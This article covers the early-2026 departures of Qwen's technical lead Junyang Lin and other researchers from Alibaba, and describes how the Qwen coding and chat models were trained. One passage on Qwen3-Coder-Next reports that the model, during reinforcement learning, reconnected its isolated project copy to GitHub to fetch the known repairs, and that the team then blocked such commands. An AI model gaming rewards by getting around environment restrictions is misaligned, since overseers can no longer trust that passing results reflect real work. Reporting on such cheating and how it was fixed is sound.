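# The departure of core Qwen researchers from Alibaba in early 2026

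## The Qwen team inside Alibaba before the departures

Between January and March 2026, Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, lost Junyang Lin, the technical lead of its Qwen AI models, and several researchers who worked under him. Binyuan Hui had led work on the coding models, Bowen Yu had led post-training, and Kaixin Li had contributed to the models that take in images. The Decoder reported the names in *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him*, citing 36Kr, a Chinese technology news site.

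### What Qwen is

Qwen is Alibaba's family of AI models, and the team that builds them goes by the same name. According to the team's documentation, the models can understand and write text, interpret images, use software tools and act as agents. Alibaba launched the first of them in April 2023 under the longer name Tongyi Qianwen, according to Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026). It launched a consumer app called Qwen in November 2025 and made Qwen the brand for all its AI work days before Lin resigned, according to Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, a translation of 36Kr's coverage.

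Outside Alibaba, the team is known for its open-weight models. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and train it further. Alibaba and most journalists call this "open source", although a developer can publish the weights while keeping the training data private. Alibaba keeps the weights of other Qwen models private and offers those models through its cloud service. Qwen's *核心概念* ("core concepts") explains the distinction.

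Alibaba did not originally plan to make its models open. Tongyi Qianwen was a closed model and Qwen started as a side project, according to Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026). *Alibaba’s Open-Source AI Journey* (2025), published by Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, dates the first open-weight release, a model with 7 billion parameters, to August 2023. A colleague at the same research lab told LatePost, a Chinese business news outlet, that the Qwen team got little attention within the company before the AI boom of 2023 and so could concentrate on improving its model. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026) translates that LatePost article and a 36Kr report on the same events into English. Much of what outsiders know about the team comes from these two reports.

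LatePost reported that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its products on top of Qwen models, and that many Chinese robotics companies start from Qwen's models for text and images. Alibaba earns nothing directly when someone downloads a model, but it benefits because developers find faults early and some of the companies that adopt Qwen go on to buy services from Alibaba Cloud, as Cheng explained. Under its licences, Alibaba let companies use many of the 2024 Qwen2.5 models commercially without asking, but it required a special arrangement for the versions with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, according to *More, Better Open Source Options*.

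Training a model like this takes two broad stages, and the Qwen team organised much of its work around them. In pre-training, the first and by far the larger stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in a body of text. For Qwen2.5, that text amounted to 18 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. If someone types "What is the capital of France?" into a model that has had only pre-training, it may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because lists of quiz questions are common on the internet. After post-training, the same model replies "Paris". Developers post-train a model partly by showing it examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results.

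### The team's size and output

The core Qwen team had just over 100 people in early March 2026, by Cheng's account. The whole research lab, including Qwen, had a few hundred. ByteDance Seed, the division that trains the models behind ByteDance's Doubao app, reportedly had close to 2,000. Because Seed is a whole division, the lab is a closer comparison than the core team, but the lab was still several times smaller than Seed.

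From 2023 to March 2026 this team released more than 400 open models, ranging from half a billion to more than two hundred billion parameters. Each size and variant counts as a separate model in that total. Qwen2.5 alone came in several sizes, with additional versions for coding and mathematics, and some of those came in a further version trained to follow instructions. A developer with a particular task and a particular computer could usually find a Qwen model to fit, and LatePost credited the wide range of sizes for Qwen's popularity with small startups.

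Nearly every account of the team at this time also cites how often Qwen models had been downloaded and how many derivatives they had, meaning models that other people have made by training a Qwen model further. Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Reports Solid Progress in AI + Cloud* (2026) reports that the family had passed one billion cumulative downloads by January 21, 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. A day later, KrASIA's *Qwen tops global open-source models* put the number of derivatives at more than 200,000.

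Neither figure fits well with the counts published around it. On January 13, eight days before the one-billion figure, the Hangzhou government's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026) reported 700 million downloads, nearly 400 open models and more than 180,000 derivatives. Qwen cannot plausibly have gained 300 million downloads in eight days. According to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*, Hugging Face counted 2,045 million Qwen downloads for 2026 up to its report in mid-August, or roughly nine million a day. At that pace, gaining 300 million takes about a month, so the 700 million figure was probably several weeks old when the city published it.

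The derivative count is harder to support. KrASIA reported that developers were making about 200 new Qwen-based models a day, and at that rate 20,000 more would take over three months. KrASIA also attributed the 200,000 to Hugging Face, but in August Hugging Face counted only 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its site, while Alibaba was claiming more than 300,000. Alibaba's totals presumably use a wider definition or include models hosted elsewhere. The 200,000 is best treated as Alibaba's own figure.

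Qwen's rank among open models is better supported. By October 2025 it had overtaken Meta's open Llama models in cumulative downloads. Its December downloads exceeded those of the next eight developers combined, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Mistral. The Hangzhou government published both comparisons, which use Hugging Face data. When The Next Web checked Alibaba's larger claims in August, it still found Qwen in first place.

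### Who reported to whom

Eddie Wu was chief executive of Alibaba Group and, as of September 2025, also chairman and chief executive of its cloud unit, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025). Jingren Zhou was the cloud unit's chief technology officer and headed Tongyi Lab, the research unit that included the Qwen team. Alibaba had created the lab in late 2022 by moving the language and vision groups of DAMO Academy, its older research institute, into the cloud business.

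Jingren Zhou joined Alibaba in 2016 as chief scientist of the cloud unit and took on both later posts in late 2022, according to Caixin Global (2026). In October 2025 he joined the Alibaba Partnership, the company's top leadership group, which had shrunk to 17 members by June 2025. Lin reported to Zhou, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026). On paper, Zhou was the only manager between Lin and the group's chief executive.

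Inside the lab, Lin ran what the Chinese press calls a vertical team, which handles every stage of a model's development itself. The table lists the team's main functions at the start of 2026.

| Function | The work | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The first, largest stage of training | Not reported |
| Post-training | Teaching the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools | Bowen Yu |
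| Reinforcement learning | Training by trial and reward, usually part of post-training | Dayiheng Liu |
| Coding | Qwen Code and the models for programming | Binyuan Hui until January, then Junyang Lin |
| Vision-language | Models that take in images as well as text | Shuai Bai |
| Infrastructure | The computing systems that training runs on | Not reported |

Some of these roles are better documented than others. LatePost named Yu as head of post-training and Hui as head of Qwen Code, and reported that Lin took over the coding work himself after Hui left. Caixin Global gave Hui a more modest title, staff research scientist focused on coding. 36Kr named Liu as reinforcement learning lead, a field that overlaps with post-training, but neither 36Kr nor LatePost explained how Liu's job differed from Yu's. Bai's position comes from Tech Buzz China's profile *BAI Shuai (白帅)* (2026), dated June,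 after the departures. He probably already led the vision-language work in January, since he was lead author of the technical report on Qwen3-VL, an earlier vision-language model, and had been a co-author on that line since its first version.

The Qwen researchers began building their own infrastructure team in mid-2025. Until then, they had relied largely on PAI, an Alibaba Cloud platform group that served several teams in Tongyi Lab. From 2025, Lin also tried to bring the people working on language, images, video and code into one effort, hoping to train models more efficiently, a person familiar with the matter told 36Kr. In October, he added what he called a "small team for robotics and embodied AI", according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba’s Qwen Technology Lead Sets Up In-House Robot AI Team* (2025).

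This growth led Qwen into areas where other groups in Tongyi Lab already worked. The Wan team worked on image and video generation, the Bailing team on speech, and a group under Zhuhong Xu on models for robots. The Qwen team proposed merging with Wan, and when the merger didn't happen, it built its own image generator, Qwen-Image. It also developed speech models. By early 2026, LatePost thought the team had begun to resemble a complete AI lab within Tongyi Lab, which was planning to split the team up by function.

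### Junyang Lin's rise

Lin, born in 1993, took a first degree in English and then a master's in linguistics and applied linguistics at Peking University, where he moved towards computing. In July 2019 he joined DAMO Academy as an algorithm engineer. His first projects were for Alibaba's shopping business. AI Engineer's *Junyang Lin* mentions KOBE, a system that wrote product descriptions for different kinds of shopper on the Taobao marketplace. He then became a key contributor to M6 and OFA, two of Alibaba's early models for handling text and images together.

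Sources disagree about when Lin took charge of Qwen. Caixin Global dated his appointment to 2022, and its later profile connected it to the creation of Tongyi Lab at the end of that year. Cheng also gave 2022, but wrote that Lin took over after Chang Zhou, the previous head of Qwen's technology, had left. That sequence conflicts with Caixin's chronology, in which Chang Zhou left for ByteDance in 2024, and with Cheng's own article, in which former colleagues credit Chang Zhou with helping to push open models through in 2023. Lahiri (2026) wrote in *Alibaba Shock* that Lin joined the Qwen team only in April 2023, the month Alibaba launched Tongyi Qianwen. NDTV's *Alibaba Group's AI Head, Who Warned Of US-China Tech Gap, Steps Down* reported that he had been building general-purpose models at Alibaba since 2022.

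Most of this is consistent if Lin ran the Qwen project from late 2022 or early 2023 while Chang Zhou held the more senior technical post, and Lin then became the leading technical figure in 2024. This sequence is a reconstruction that none of these articles sets out.

Lin reached P10 in 2025, at 32. Alibaba ranks employees on two ladders, P for professionals such as engineers and product managers and M for managers, and higher numbers are more senior. Chen, in *Alibaba stops showing job level in internal communications*, equated P10 with vice-president and P12 with president; an algorithm engineer interviewed for that article was a P6. LatePost, Caixin Global and Zhang (2026), in *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three*, called Lin the youngest person at Alibaba to hold the rank of P10, while 36Kr called him one of the youngest.

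Insiders also disagree about how much of Qwen's direction came from Lin. The former colleagues who spoke to 36Kr credited Chang Zhou, Lin and other leaders with pushing Alibaba to commit to open models early. Insiders cited by Caixin Global said that Jingren Zhou had defined the open-source strategy. Both accounts can be true, since an executive can set a policy that subordinates have argued for. Lin's standing with the team is less disputed. More than one member told 36Kr that his leadership was a main reason Qwen had got so far with fewer resources than its competitors. People close to him said he wanted leaders with small egos, and told the heads of smaller groups that their most important job was to recruit people better than themselves.

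Yu and Hui had also started their careers at Alibaba, joining DAMO Academy in 2022. Yu, one of that year's "Alibaba Stars", had a doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Hui had a master's degree from Tianjin University. Like Lin, they had worked on the early training of the first Qwen model.

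## Who left and when, from January to March 2026

Hui left first, resigning in January 2026 to go to Meta, LatePost reported. Neither LatePost nor the other outlets gave the exact day. LatePost was still presenting his departure as news on March 4, so few people outside Alibaba can have known before then. Lin took over Hui's coding work and seems to have planned to expand it. In the last week of February he was still sharing job advertisements for Qwen's coding agent on social media, according to the LatePost article that Geopolitechs translated.

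### March 2 to March 4

On March 2, Alibaba announced that it was retiring the name Tongyi Qianwen, according to Taibo's *Suddenly! Lin Junyang, the leader of Alibaba's Qianwen Big Model* (2026). That evening the team released four open-weight models, Qwen3.5-0.8B, 2B, 4B and 9B. The last number in each name is the parameter count in billions, and models this small can run on a laptop. City News Service's *Tech Chief of Alibaba's Qwen Team Abruptly Steps Down* (2026) reported that Elon Musk praised the models' "impressive intelligence density" on X and that Lin replied to him there.

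Lin handed in his resignation the next afternoon, March 3, according to LatePost. 36Kr gave the same date. TechNode's *Qwen technical lead Lin Junyang leaves Alibaba, sources say* (2026) did too, but it summarised LatePost and so isn't independent support. A small circle within the Qwen team heard the news soon afterwards, and one colleague reportedly broke down in tears. Most of the team probably learned of it only on March 4, the date 36Kr gave for employees finding out.

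At 00:11 on March 4, Beijing time, Lin wrote on X: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." He gave no reason and did not mention a new job.

American and Chinese outlets date this post differently because of the time difference. In early March, Beijing is 13 hours ahead of New York and 16 ahead of California, so Lin's post went up at 11:11 on Tuesday morning in New York and 8:11 in California. Haider (2026), in *Elon Musk Praised Alibaba's LLM. Then Its Leader Quit*, therefore dated the announcement to Tuesday, March 3. Lin had submitted his resignation on March 3 in Beijing, roughly half a day before he posted, so the two events are easy to confuse.

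Hui then wrote "bye qwen, me too" on X. Kaixin Li, who had worked on Qwen3.5 and on the vision-language and coding models, also posted a farewell, expressing pride in the team's achievements.

Hui left in January but did not announce it until March, which confused the coverage. 36Kr accurately listed him among the people who announced their departures alongside Lin, but other outlets treated the announcement as a resignation. Haider and The Decoder both counted him among those who "followed" Lin's exit, and *Qwen Core Team Resigns* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) lists his post first among the departures after Lin's. The January date is much better supported. LatePost, Reuters and Caixin Global all reported it, and LatePost also gave two details that fit it, Hui's new employer and Lin's takeover of the coding work.

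Yu's departure date is harder to establish. LatePost reported that he formally left on "the same day", but the passage mentions both Lin's resignation on March 3 and Lin's post on March 4. Reuters cited LatePost and took the day to be Wednesday, March 4. Caixin Global also gave Wednesday, in nearly the same words as Reuters. Zhang dated Yu's exit to March 2 without naming a source. The rest of Zhang's account follows LatePost closely, so March 2 may be a slip, though it could have been Yu's last working day. March 4 is the better choice, but the outlets that support it may all be relying on a single LatePost report.

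At about 13:00 on March 4, Tongyi Lab held an emergency all-staff meeting. Cheng's article, an edited adaptation of 36Kr's report, puts it at around noon, but two closer translations, in Geopolitechs and Willison's *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (2026), give 13:00. Eddie Wu and Jingren Zhou took the Qwen team's questions about resources and the restructuring, but the meeting didn't settle Lin's future. About an hour later, Lin posted to his contacts on the messaging app WeChat that his Qwen "brothers" should carry on as planned, but he didn't mention coming back.

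### When Lin's departure became final

For most of March 4, outsiders could not tell whether Lin was leaving Alibaba or only the Qwen team. Taibo suggested he might be moving to another part of the company. 36Kr reported that he had not agreed the details with Alibaba and that senior managers were still in close contact with him. A source told Recode China AI that he had not left yet, but the newsletter concluded from accounts of the staff meeting that he had little chance of returning.

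On March 5, Alibaba confirmed in a letter to staff that Lin was leaving, and it announced a task force to speed up model development (Pan and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit*).

His last day at work is less certain. According to a timeline published with Caixin Global's profile of Lin, he completed the resignation procedures by March 3 and posted an emotional farewell on WeChat on March 7, his last day. Caixin labels the timeline as AI-generated, and the summaries beside it place his resignation in 2024 in one passage and 2025 in another. The March 3 entry also conflicts with 36Kr's report that he and Alibaba were still working out the details a day later. March 7 is plausible but uncertain, and it would be an odd last day because it was a Saturday.

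### Whether Lin was forced out

Rumours that Alibaba had pushed Lin out began circulating almost at once. The main evidence is a comment from a Qwen contributor who also helped maintain ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models. Taibo reported that this colleague wrote of being heartbroken and of believing that Lin had not chosen to leave. The two had worked together on the small-model launch on the evening of March 2, so the colleague may well have known something about the circumstances.

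The comment would fit a dismissal, but it could equally mean that Lin resigned because the company was about to break up his team. Tongyi Lab was planning to do that, which would have left him managing much less. Recode China AI took the second view, arguing that the reorganisation, competition for resources and commercial pressure had together pushed him out.

36Kr looked into the rumours and confirmed that Lin had submitted his resignation himself. That doesn't rule out pressure from Alibaba, since companies often ask senior people to resign rather than dismiss them. But Alibaba's behaviour over the next two days suggests that it had not arranged his exit. Companies that do so normally have a successor and a statement ready, and Alibaba had neither. Thirteen hours after Lin's post, its chief executive was answering questions at an emergency meeting and its managers were still in talks with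 Lin. Alibaba did not confirm the departure to staff until the next day.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, suspected that Lin had resigned because Alibaba had put a new researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge of Qwen, but he added that this was unconfirmed. 36Kr reported that the role and reporting line of the researcher, Hao Zhou, were still under discussion as of the meeting. Zhou was expected to take over Yu's post-training work, a smaller job than Lin's.

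LatePost also reported that the resignation surprised Alibaba. This deserves somewhat less weight, because it comes from unnamed people and Alibaba would have good reason to prefer that version. Lin was recruiting in late February and launching models on March 2, which suggests he made up his mind late but is also consistent with his having just been told to go.

The decision to resign was probably Lin's own, though he made it under conditions he had not chosen. None of these reports contains good evidence that Alibaba asked him to leave. Lin did not give a reason for leaving in his post or respond to Reuters' request for comment.

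### How many people left

The March coverage names four people. The table shows what is known about each of them and includes the unnamed researchers 36Kr mentioned.

| Who | Position | When they left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junyang Lin | Technical lead | Resigned March 3, announced March 4 | His own post and Alibaba's letter to staff |
| Bowen Yu | Head of post-training | Probably March 4 | LatePost and 36Kr |
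| Binyuan Hui | Head of Qwen Code | January, with a public farewell on March 4 | His own post and LatePost |
| Kaixin Li | Contributor to several models | Announced March 4 | Li's own post |
| Younger researchers, unnamed | Not reported | Resignations reported on the day of Lin's announcement | 36Kr |

Reuters and Zhang counted three senior departures for the year. That count leaves out Li, who did not run a part of the team. Recode China AI printed Li's name as "Lin Kaixin".

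The number of younger researchers who left is the least certain part of the count. In the translation of a 36Kr report that Willison quoted, "many" of them resigned on the same day. Cheng, citing the same report, writes "several" and adds that they had reportedly submitted resignation letters. The Decoder writes "a number of". All three accounts rely on the 36Kr report, which gives no names or figure, and someone who submits a resignation letter in haste may still withdraw it. Yicai (2026) reported that Alibaba denied on March 6 that Qwen faced mass resignations.

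Social media posts also don't reliably show how many people left. Several team members wrote "Qwen is nothing without its people", adapting a line that OpenAI's employees had used during that company's leadership crisis. The phrase expresses loyalty to colleagues, and most of the OpenAI employees who posted the original stayed in their jobs, so posting it doesn't necessarily mean that someone was leaving.

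Too few people are known to have left to easily justify calling the departures an exodus, as several accounts do. The core team had slightly more than 100 people, so the three named departures in March were about 3 percent of it, or just under 4 percent with Hui included. Even if ten younger researchers had also left, a guess used only to test the claim, roughly seven in eight would have remained.

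The loss looks much heavier when measured by responsibility. Qwen lost Lin, its overall technical lead, and two of the four people known to have run its main functions, Yu and Hui. The other two stayed at first. Dayiheng Liu, the reinforcement learning lead, put the team's questions to management at the March 4 meeting, and Shuai Bai was still working on the vision-language models in June. Lin had also been running the coding work since January, so his exit left that job vacant for the second time in about two months.

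The word "exodus" is easier to defend when applied to all of Tongyi Lab over a longer period. Chang Zhou, who had led the technical work on its large models, left in July 2024, and Taibo reported that more than a dozen members of his team followed him to ByteDance. In 2025 the lab lost Zhijie Yan, its head of speech, in February; Liefeng Bo, its head of applied vision, in April; and Fei Huang, its former head of language processing, whose exit became public in December. With Hui, Yu and Lin, that makes seven senior people in about 20 months. Recode China AI described the 2026 departures as the third wave since 2022, when DAMO Academy laid off around 30 percent of its staff and several prominent scientists left.

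### Immediate reactions

Developers outside China responded within hours. By 4:00 a.m. Beijing time, less than four hours after Lin posted, his message had more than 5,000 likes and over 700 comments, most of them thanking the Qwen team and the wider open-model community. Yuchen Jin, chief technology officer of the computing company Hyperbolic Labs, called it the "end of an era". Some commenters guessed that Musk, who had just praised the small models, had made Lin a lucrative offer. Taibo reported this as speculation, and nothing else in the coverage supports it.

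People close to Lin were mostly sad and surprised. "It's bittersweet. He really loved Qwen," one told LatePost. According to the summary of Caixin Global's profile, Alibaba Cloud employees expected the project to suffer in the short term but thought the longer-term damage would be limited if the company kept investing.

Willison had been testing the Qwen3.5 models and found even the smallest ones he tried notably effective for their size. He hoped the series would not be the team's last. He thought the chief executive's attendance at the meeting showed that Alibaba understood how serious the resignations were and might still persuade some people to stay.

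An investor told 36Kr that "if this group really leaves", Qwen could fall at least six months to a year behind while Alibaba rebuilt the team. A ByteDance executive who works on AI said Lin was worth 100 million US dollars or more. Cheng cautioned that this was a personal opinion, not a market price. The remark is better evidence of how competitors regarded Lin than of how much Alibaba lost when he left.

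The stock market's reaction to Lin's resignation is difficult to separate from other news. Reuters' *Alibaba's Qwen AI division head becomes latest exec to leave this year* reports that Alibaba's shares were down 4 percent in Hong Kong on the afternoon of March 4, while the market as a whole had fallen 2.8 percent because investors were worried about the Iran war. The resignation might explain at most the 1.2-point difference, and probably less, since large technology shares often fall further than the market in a broad selloff. The 4 percent figure is also from during the day, not the close.

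## Binyuan Hui, the coding models and the move to Meta

Binyuan Hui ran the group that made Qwen's models for programming. 36Kr reported, in a passage that Willison quoted, that he was in charge of training coding agents from pre-training to post-training. His group therefore handled every stage itself, much as the larger Qwen team did. His title was head of Qwen Code, which is also the name of a program that Alibaba released in July 2025. Developers install the program and type instructions to have a Qwen model do programming work. Hui's title referred to training the models, according to Tech Buzz China's *HUI Binyuan (惠彬原)* (2026). English reports sometimes get his name wrong, printing "Huibin" (Geopolitechs) or "Hui Bin".

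Born in 1999, Hui entered university at 15 and first came to Alibaba as an intern in DAMO Academy's dialogue group. His early research was on turning questions in ordinary language, such as "which customers ordered twice in May?", into database queries. He was second author of the paper that introduced BIRD, a test of this skill that the Qwen team was still using to evaluate its coding models in 2026.

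### How the team trained Qwen2.5-Coder

The team built its coding models by taking pre-trained general Qwen models and training them further on text that was mostly code. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes this process for six models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

The Qwen team started with public code from GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share projects. They took projects created before February 2024, in 92 programming languages, and filtered the files with fixed rules. To find text that explains code, such as tutorials and documentation, they searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, using small classifiers that sort pages mostly by surface features. Larger classifiers brought no significant benefit. After four rounds of filtering, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 46.8 percent on two tests of short Python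 programs, up from 41.6 percent.

The team also used its previous coding model, CodeQwen1.5, to generate some of the training data. They ran the generated code and kept only what executed. This check could not catch programs that ran but gave wrong answers.

The team tried three mixtures of training data on the 7-billion-parameter model, and the best overall was 70 percent code, 20 percent ordinary text and 10 percent mathematics. With this mixture, the model scored 48.3 on the common coding tests and 64.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on code alone gave a slightly higher coding score, 49.8, but only 23.8 on GSM8K. Hui and colleagues wrote that the 70 percent mixture outperformed even those with more code, which is true of the average across all the tests but not of the coding tests alone.

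Most of the training, 5.2 trillion tokens, used individual files. For roughly 300 billion more, the team joined the files of whole projects so that the model could learn how code in one file depends on code in another. In both stages, the team also trained the model to fill in missing code in the middle of a file, a skill programming tools need to complete a line.

In post-training, the team first trained the model on tens of millions of rough examples of instructions and answers, then on millions of better ones. For self-contained problems, the team then generated test cases, ran the model's competing answers against them and trained the model to prefer the answers that did better. For problems that were harder to test, another language model judged the answers.

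The results were strong for the models' size. Before post-training, the 7-billion-parameter version solved 61.6 percent of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, while a DeepSeek coding model with 33 billion parameters solved 54.9 percent. But the DeepSeek model scored higher on BigCodeBench, a harder test with more complex instructions, with 49.1 to the Qwen model's 45.8.

### Reinforcement learning on real software

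Each HumanEval problem involves writing one short function. Programmers more often have to find and fix a bug in a large project without breaking anything else, and the team trained its next models to do that.

Alibaba released the largest Qwen3-Coder model in July 2025. It has 480 billion parameters but uses only 35 billion for each token, so it needs much less computation than its full size suggests. The training text grew to 7.5 trillion tokens, again 70 percent code, and the team used Qwen2.5-Coder to clean and rewrite the noisier parts, according to Qwen's announcement.

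The bigger change was in reinforcement learning. Suppose a project has a calendar function that crashes on February 29. The model gets a description of the bug and its own isolated copy of the project. It searches the files, edits the code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. When it stops, a set of tests runs automatically. If they pass, the model gets a reward, and training makes the steps it took more likely in future. One attempt can take dozens of steps and training needs many attempts, so the team built a system that could run 20,000 isolated environments at once on Alibaba Cloud.

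The best-known test of this skill is SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source Python projects. C# Corner's *Qwen3-Coder* gives the model's score as 69.6 percent when it could take up to 500 turns and 67.0 percent otherwise. The cloud company Nebius listed 66.5 percent in *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B*. Qwen described the model as comparable to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and as the best open model on this test.

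A fuller account of the method appeared only after Hui had left. In *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) explained how they made the practice tasks for a later and much smaller model. They collected pull requests, the changes that programmers propose to a project, and split each one into the faulty code, the repair and the tests. An AI agent then built a working copy of the project and a script that had to distinguish the faulty version from the repaired one. This gave them 807,693 tasks from about 53,000 projects. They made another 851,898 by planting bugs in working software, keeping a bug only if it made the project's existing tests fail and undoing it made them pass again.

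A reward for passing tests can also teach a model to cheat. The faults came from public projects, so the correct repairs were already on GitHub. The team had removed each copy's links to the original project and deleted later versions of the code, but during training the model learned to find the repairs by reconnecting its copy to GitHub or downloading the project again. The model needed the internet to install software and read documentation, so the team blocked only commands that combined a link to a code repository with a networking tool such as git or curl. After inspecting the model's attempts by hand, Cao and colleagues concluded that the rule had effectively eliminated the cheating. With the block in place, the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130 during training, as the model learned to work on a problem for longer.

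The table compares the three generations.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder | Qwen3-Coder (largest) | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Parameters | 0.5 to 32 billion, in six sizes | 480 billion, 35 billion active | 80 billion, 3 billion active |
| Code-heavy training text | 5.5 trillion tokens | 7.5 trillion tokens | "Trillions" of tokens |
| Longest input without extension methods | About 33,000 tokens | About 262,000 tokens | About 262,000 tokens |
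| Reported scale of practice on software tasks | None | 20,000 environments at once | About 1.66 million tasks built |

Qwen3-Coder-Next scored between 70.6 and 71.3 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, depending on the software used to run it. The largest Qwen3-Coder scored about the same under different turn limits, but used more than ten times as many active parameters. Claude Opus 4.5, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, scored between 77.8 and 79.0 percent in the same tests as Qwen3-Coder-Next. The gap was wider on longer and harder tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, Qwen3-Coder-Next's best result was 36.2 percent and Opus 4.5's was 58.4 percent.

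All these scores are now out of date as a guide to what AI can do. By December 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had largely solved many benchmarks that were hard in 2025. A score of about 70 percent on SWE-Bench Verified was good for an open model when Hui left, but would not be close to the best today.

### Hui's part in the work

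The author lists support 36Kr's description of Hui's job, some more strongly than others. Hui is listed first on the Qwen2.5-Coder report. He shares equal credit for the core work with three other authors, and Junyang Lin is the corresponding author. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists Hui among more than 40 core contributors in alphabetical order, so his place near the top doesn't show how much he contributed. The Qwen3-Coder-Next list, also alphabetical, has 20 core contributors, including Hui, Lin and Kaixin Li.

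The paper on which the team based its method for building tasks from pull requests is better evidence of Hui's seniority. He is its last author, just after Lin, and in computer science the last position often goes to the person who directed the research. The paper came out in February 2026, but Hui's name on it is consistent with his leaving Alibaba in January, because research papers take time to finish.

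The list of 20 also gives a rough idea of how many people worked on coding. Some may have been interns or belonged mainly to other groups, so Hui's own staff was probably smaller.

36Kr added that Hui had recently worked on robotics. LatePost reported that Qwen was developing vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements for a robot. Neither outlet described Hui's part in this. Coding and robotics are related because in both a model acts, gets feedback and tries again. But software is much easier to practise on, because a computer can run thousands of copies of a project and check each one automatically.

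### The move to Meta

Lu (2026), in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, agreed with LatePost that Hui had joined Meta in January. Lin then ran the coding group himself, for about two months at most. He knew the work well, as the corresponding author of the 2024 report and a core contributor to the latest model. But he was also leading the rest of Qwen, which released Qwen3.5 during those weeks. He was recruiting in late February, possibly because he wanted to hand off some of the work. After he left, the managers who reorganised Qwen had to choose a longer-term head for the coding group.

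Tech Buzz China's profile, dated June 10, 2026, lists Hui as a senior research scientist at FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab. No other source found names his unit or title, and neither Hui nor Meta appears to have confirmed them. The profile also contradicts itself, dating his move to January but describing him as part of an exodus that followed Lin's departure. His employment at Meta is well supported because LatePost reported it separately, but his position at FAIR is only probable.

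Hui's publications are weak evidence either way. Hugging Face's *Binyuan Hui* listed 28 papers in June 2026, and the newest was the February paper from his time at Qwen, but a researcher who changed jobs in January might well have published nothing new by June. The June profile is also the latest sign that Hui was at Meta, so his position at the end of 2026 is unconfirmed.

Meta had clear reasons to want someone with Hui's experience. It was trying to catch up in coding, as The Information's *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI* describes, and it already knew Qwen's work. NetEase's *Meta Said to Shift to Profit-Driven AI Model Development Using Alibaba's Qwen* cites a December 2025 Bloomberg report that Meta was using Qwen and other outside models to train a new system of its own, code-named Avocado.

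Hui was not the first researcher to leave a leading Chinese AI team for Meta. TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance’s Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025) reported in November that Siyuan Qiao had left ByteDance for Meta. Qiao had a doctorate from Johns Hopkins University and had worked at Google, so for him the move was partly a return to American industry, whereas Hui had begun his career at Alibaba.

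In August 2026, Meta released a coding agent, Muse Code, and a model to go with it, Muse Spark 1.2. *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Meta said it had put far more computing power into training on coding tasks and had made the practice environments more varied. Hui's group had used much the same approach at Alibaba, so his value to Meta is easy to see, but there is no direct evidence that he worked on either product.

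## Bowen Yu, post-training and the move to ByteDance

According to the 36Kr report that Willison quoted, Bowen Yu ran Qwen's post-training and led development of the Qwen-Instruct models, the versions meant for conversation and everyday tasks. Tech Buzz China's *YU Bowen (郁博文)* (2026) reports that Qwen's chat models repeatedly ranked in the top ten on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

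As a doctoral student, Yu worked on information extraction, which turns text into structured records, such as a list of company acquisitions. He treated the task as building a graph of connected items, according to gmt8press' *Exposing a thousand questions, Yu Bowen joins ByteDance* (2026). This helped with names that overlap or sit inside one another, as "Bank of China" does in "Bank of China Tower".

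### How the team post-trained Qwen3

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages of post-training for the two largest Qwen3 models (32 billion and 235 billion parameters). Yu is one of 60 core contributors, but the list is alphabetical and does not show who worked on which stage, so the main evidence that he ran this process is his job title. Qwen3 is now far behind the strongest models, but its pipeline is still a good guide to the decisions a head of post-training makes.

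The team began with a "cold start", in which the model learned from worked examples. They collected problems in mathematics, programming, logic and science that came with a known answer or a set of tests. They used an older Qwen model to remove problems whose answers were hard to check and problems it could solve without reasoning step by step. QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. The team threw out solutions with wrong answers, heavy repetition, obvious guessing or odd switches between languages. When QwQ-32B kept failing on a problem, human annotators checked its answers.

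They then trained on only a small, carefully chosen part of this material. They wanted to teach the model to reason at length and leave most of the improvement to reinforcement learning, so they kept both the examples and the training steps to a minimum. Yang, Li and colleagues gave no before-and-after scores for this stage.

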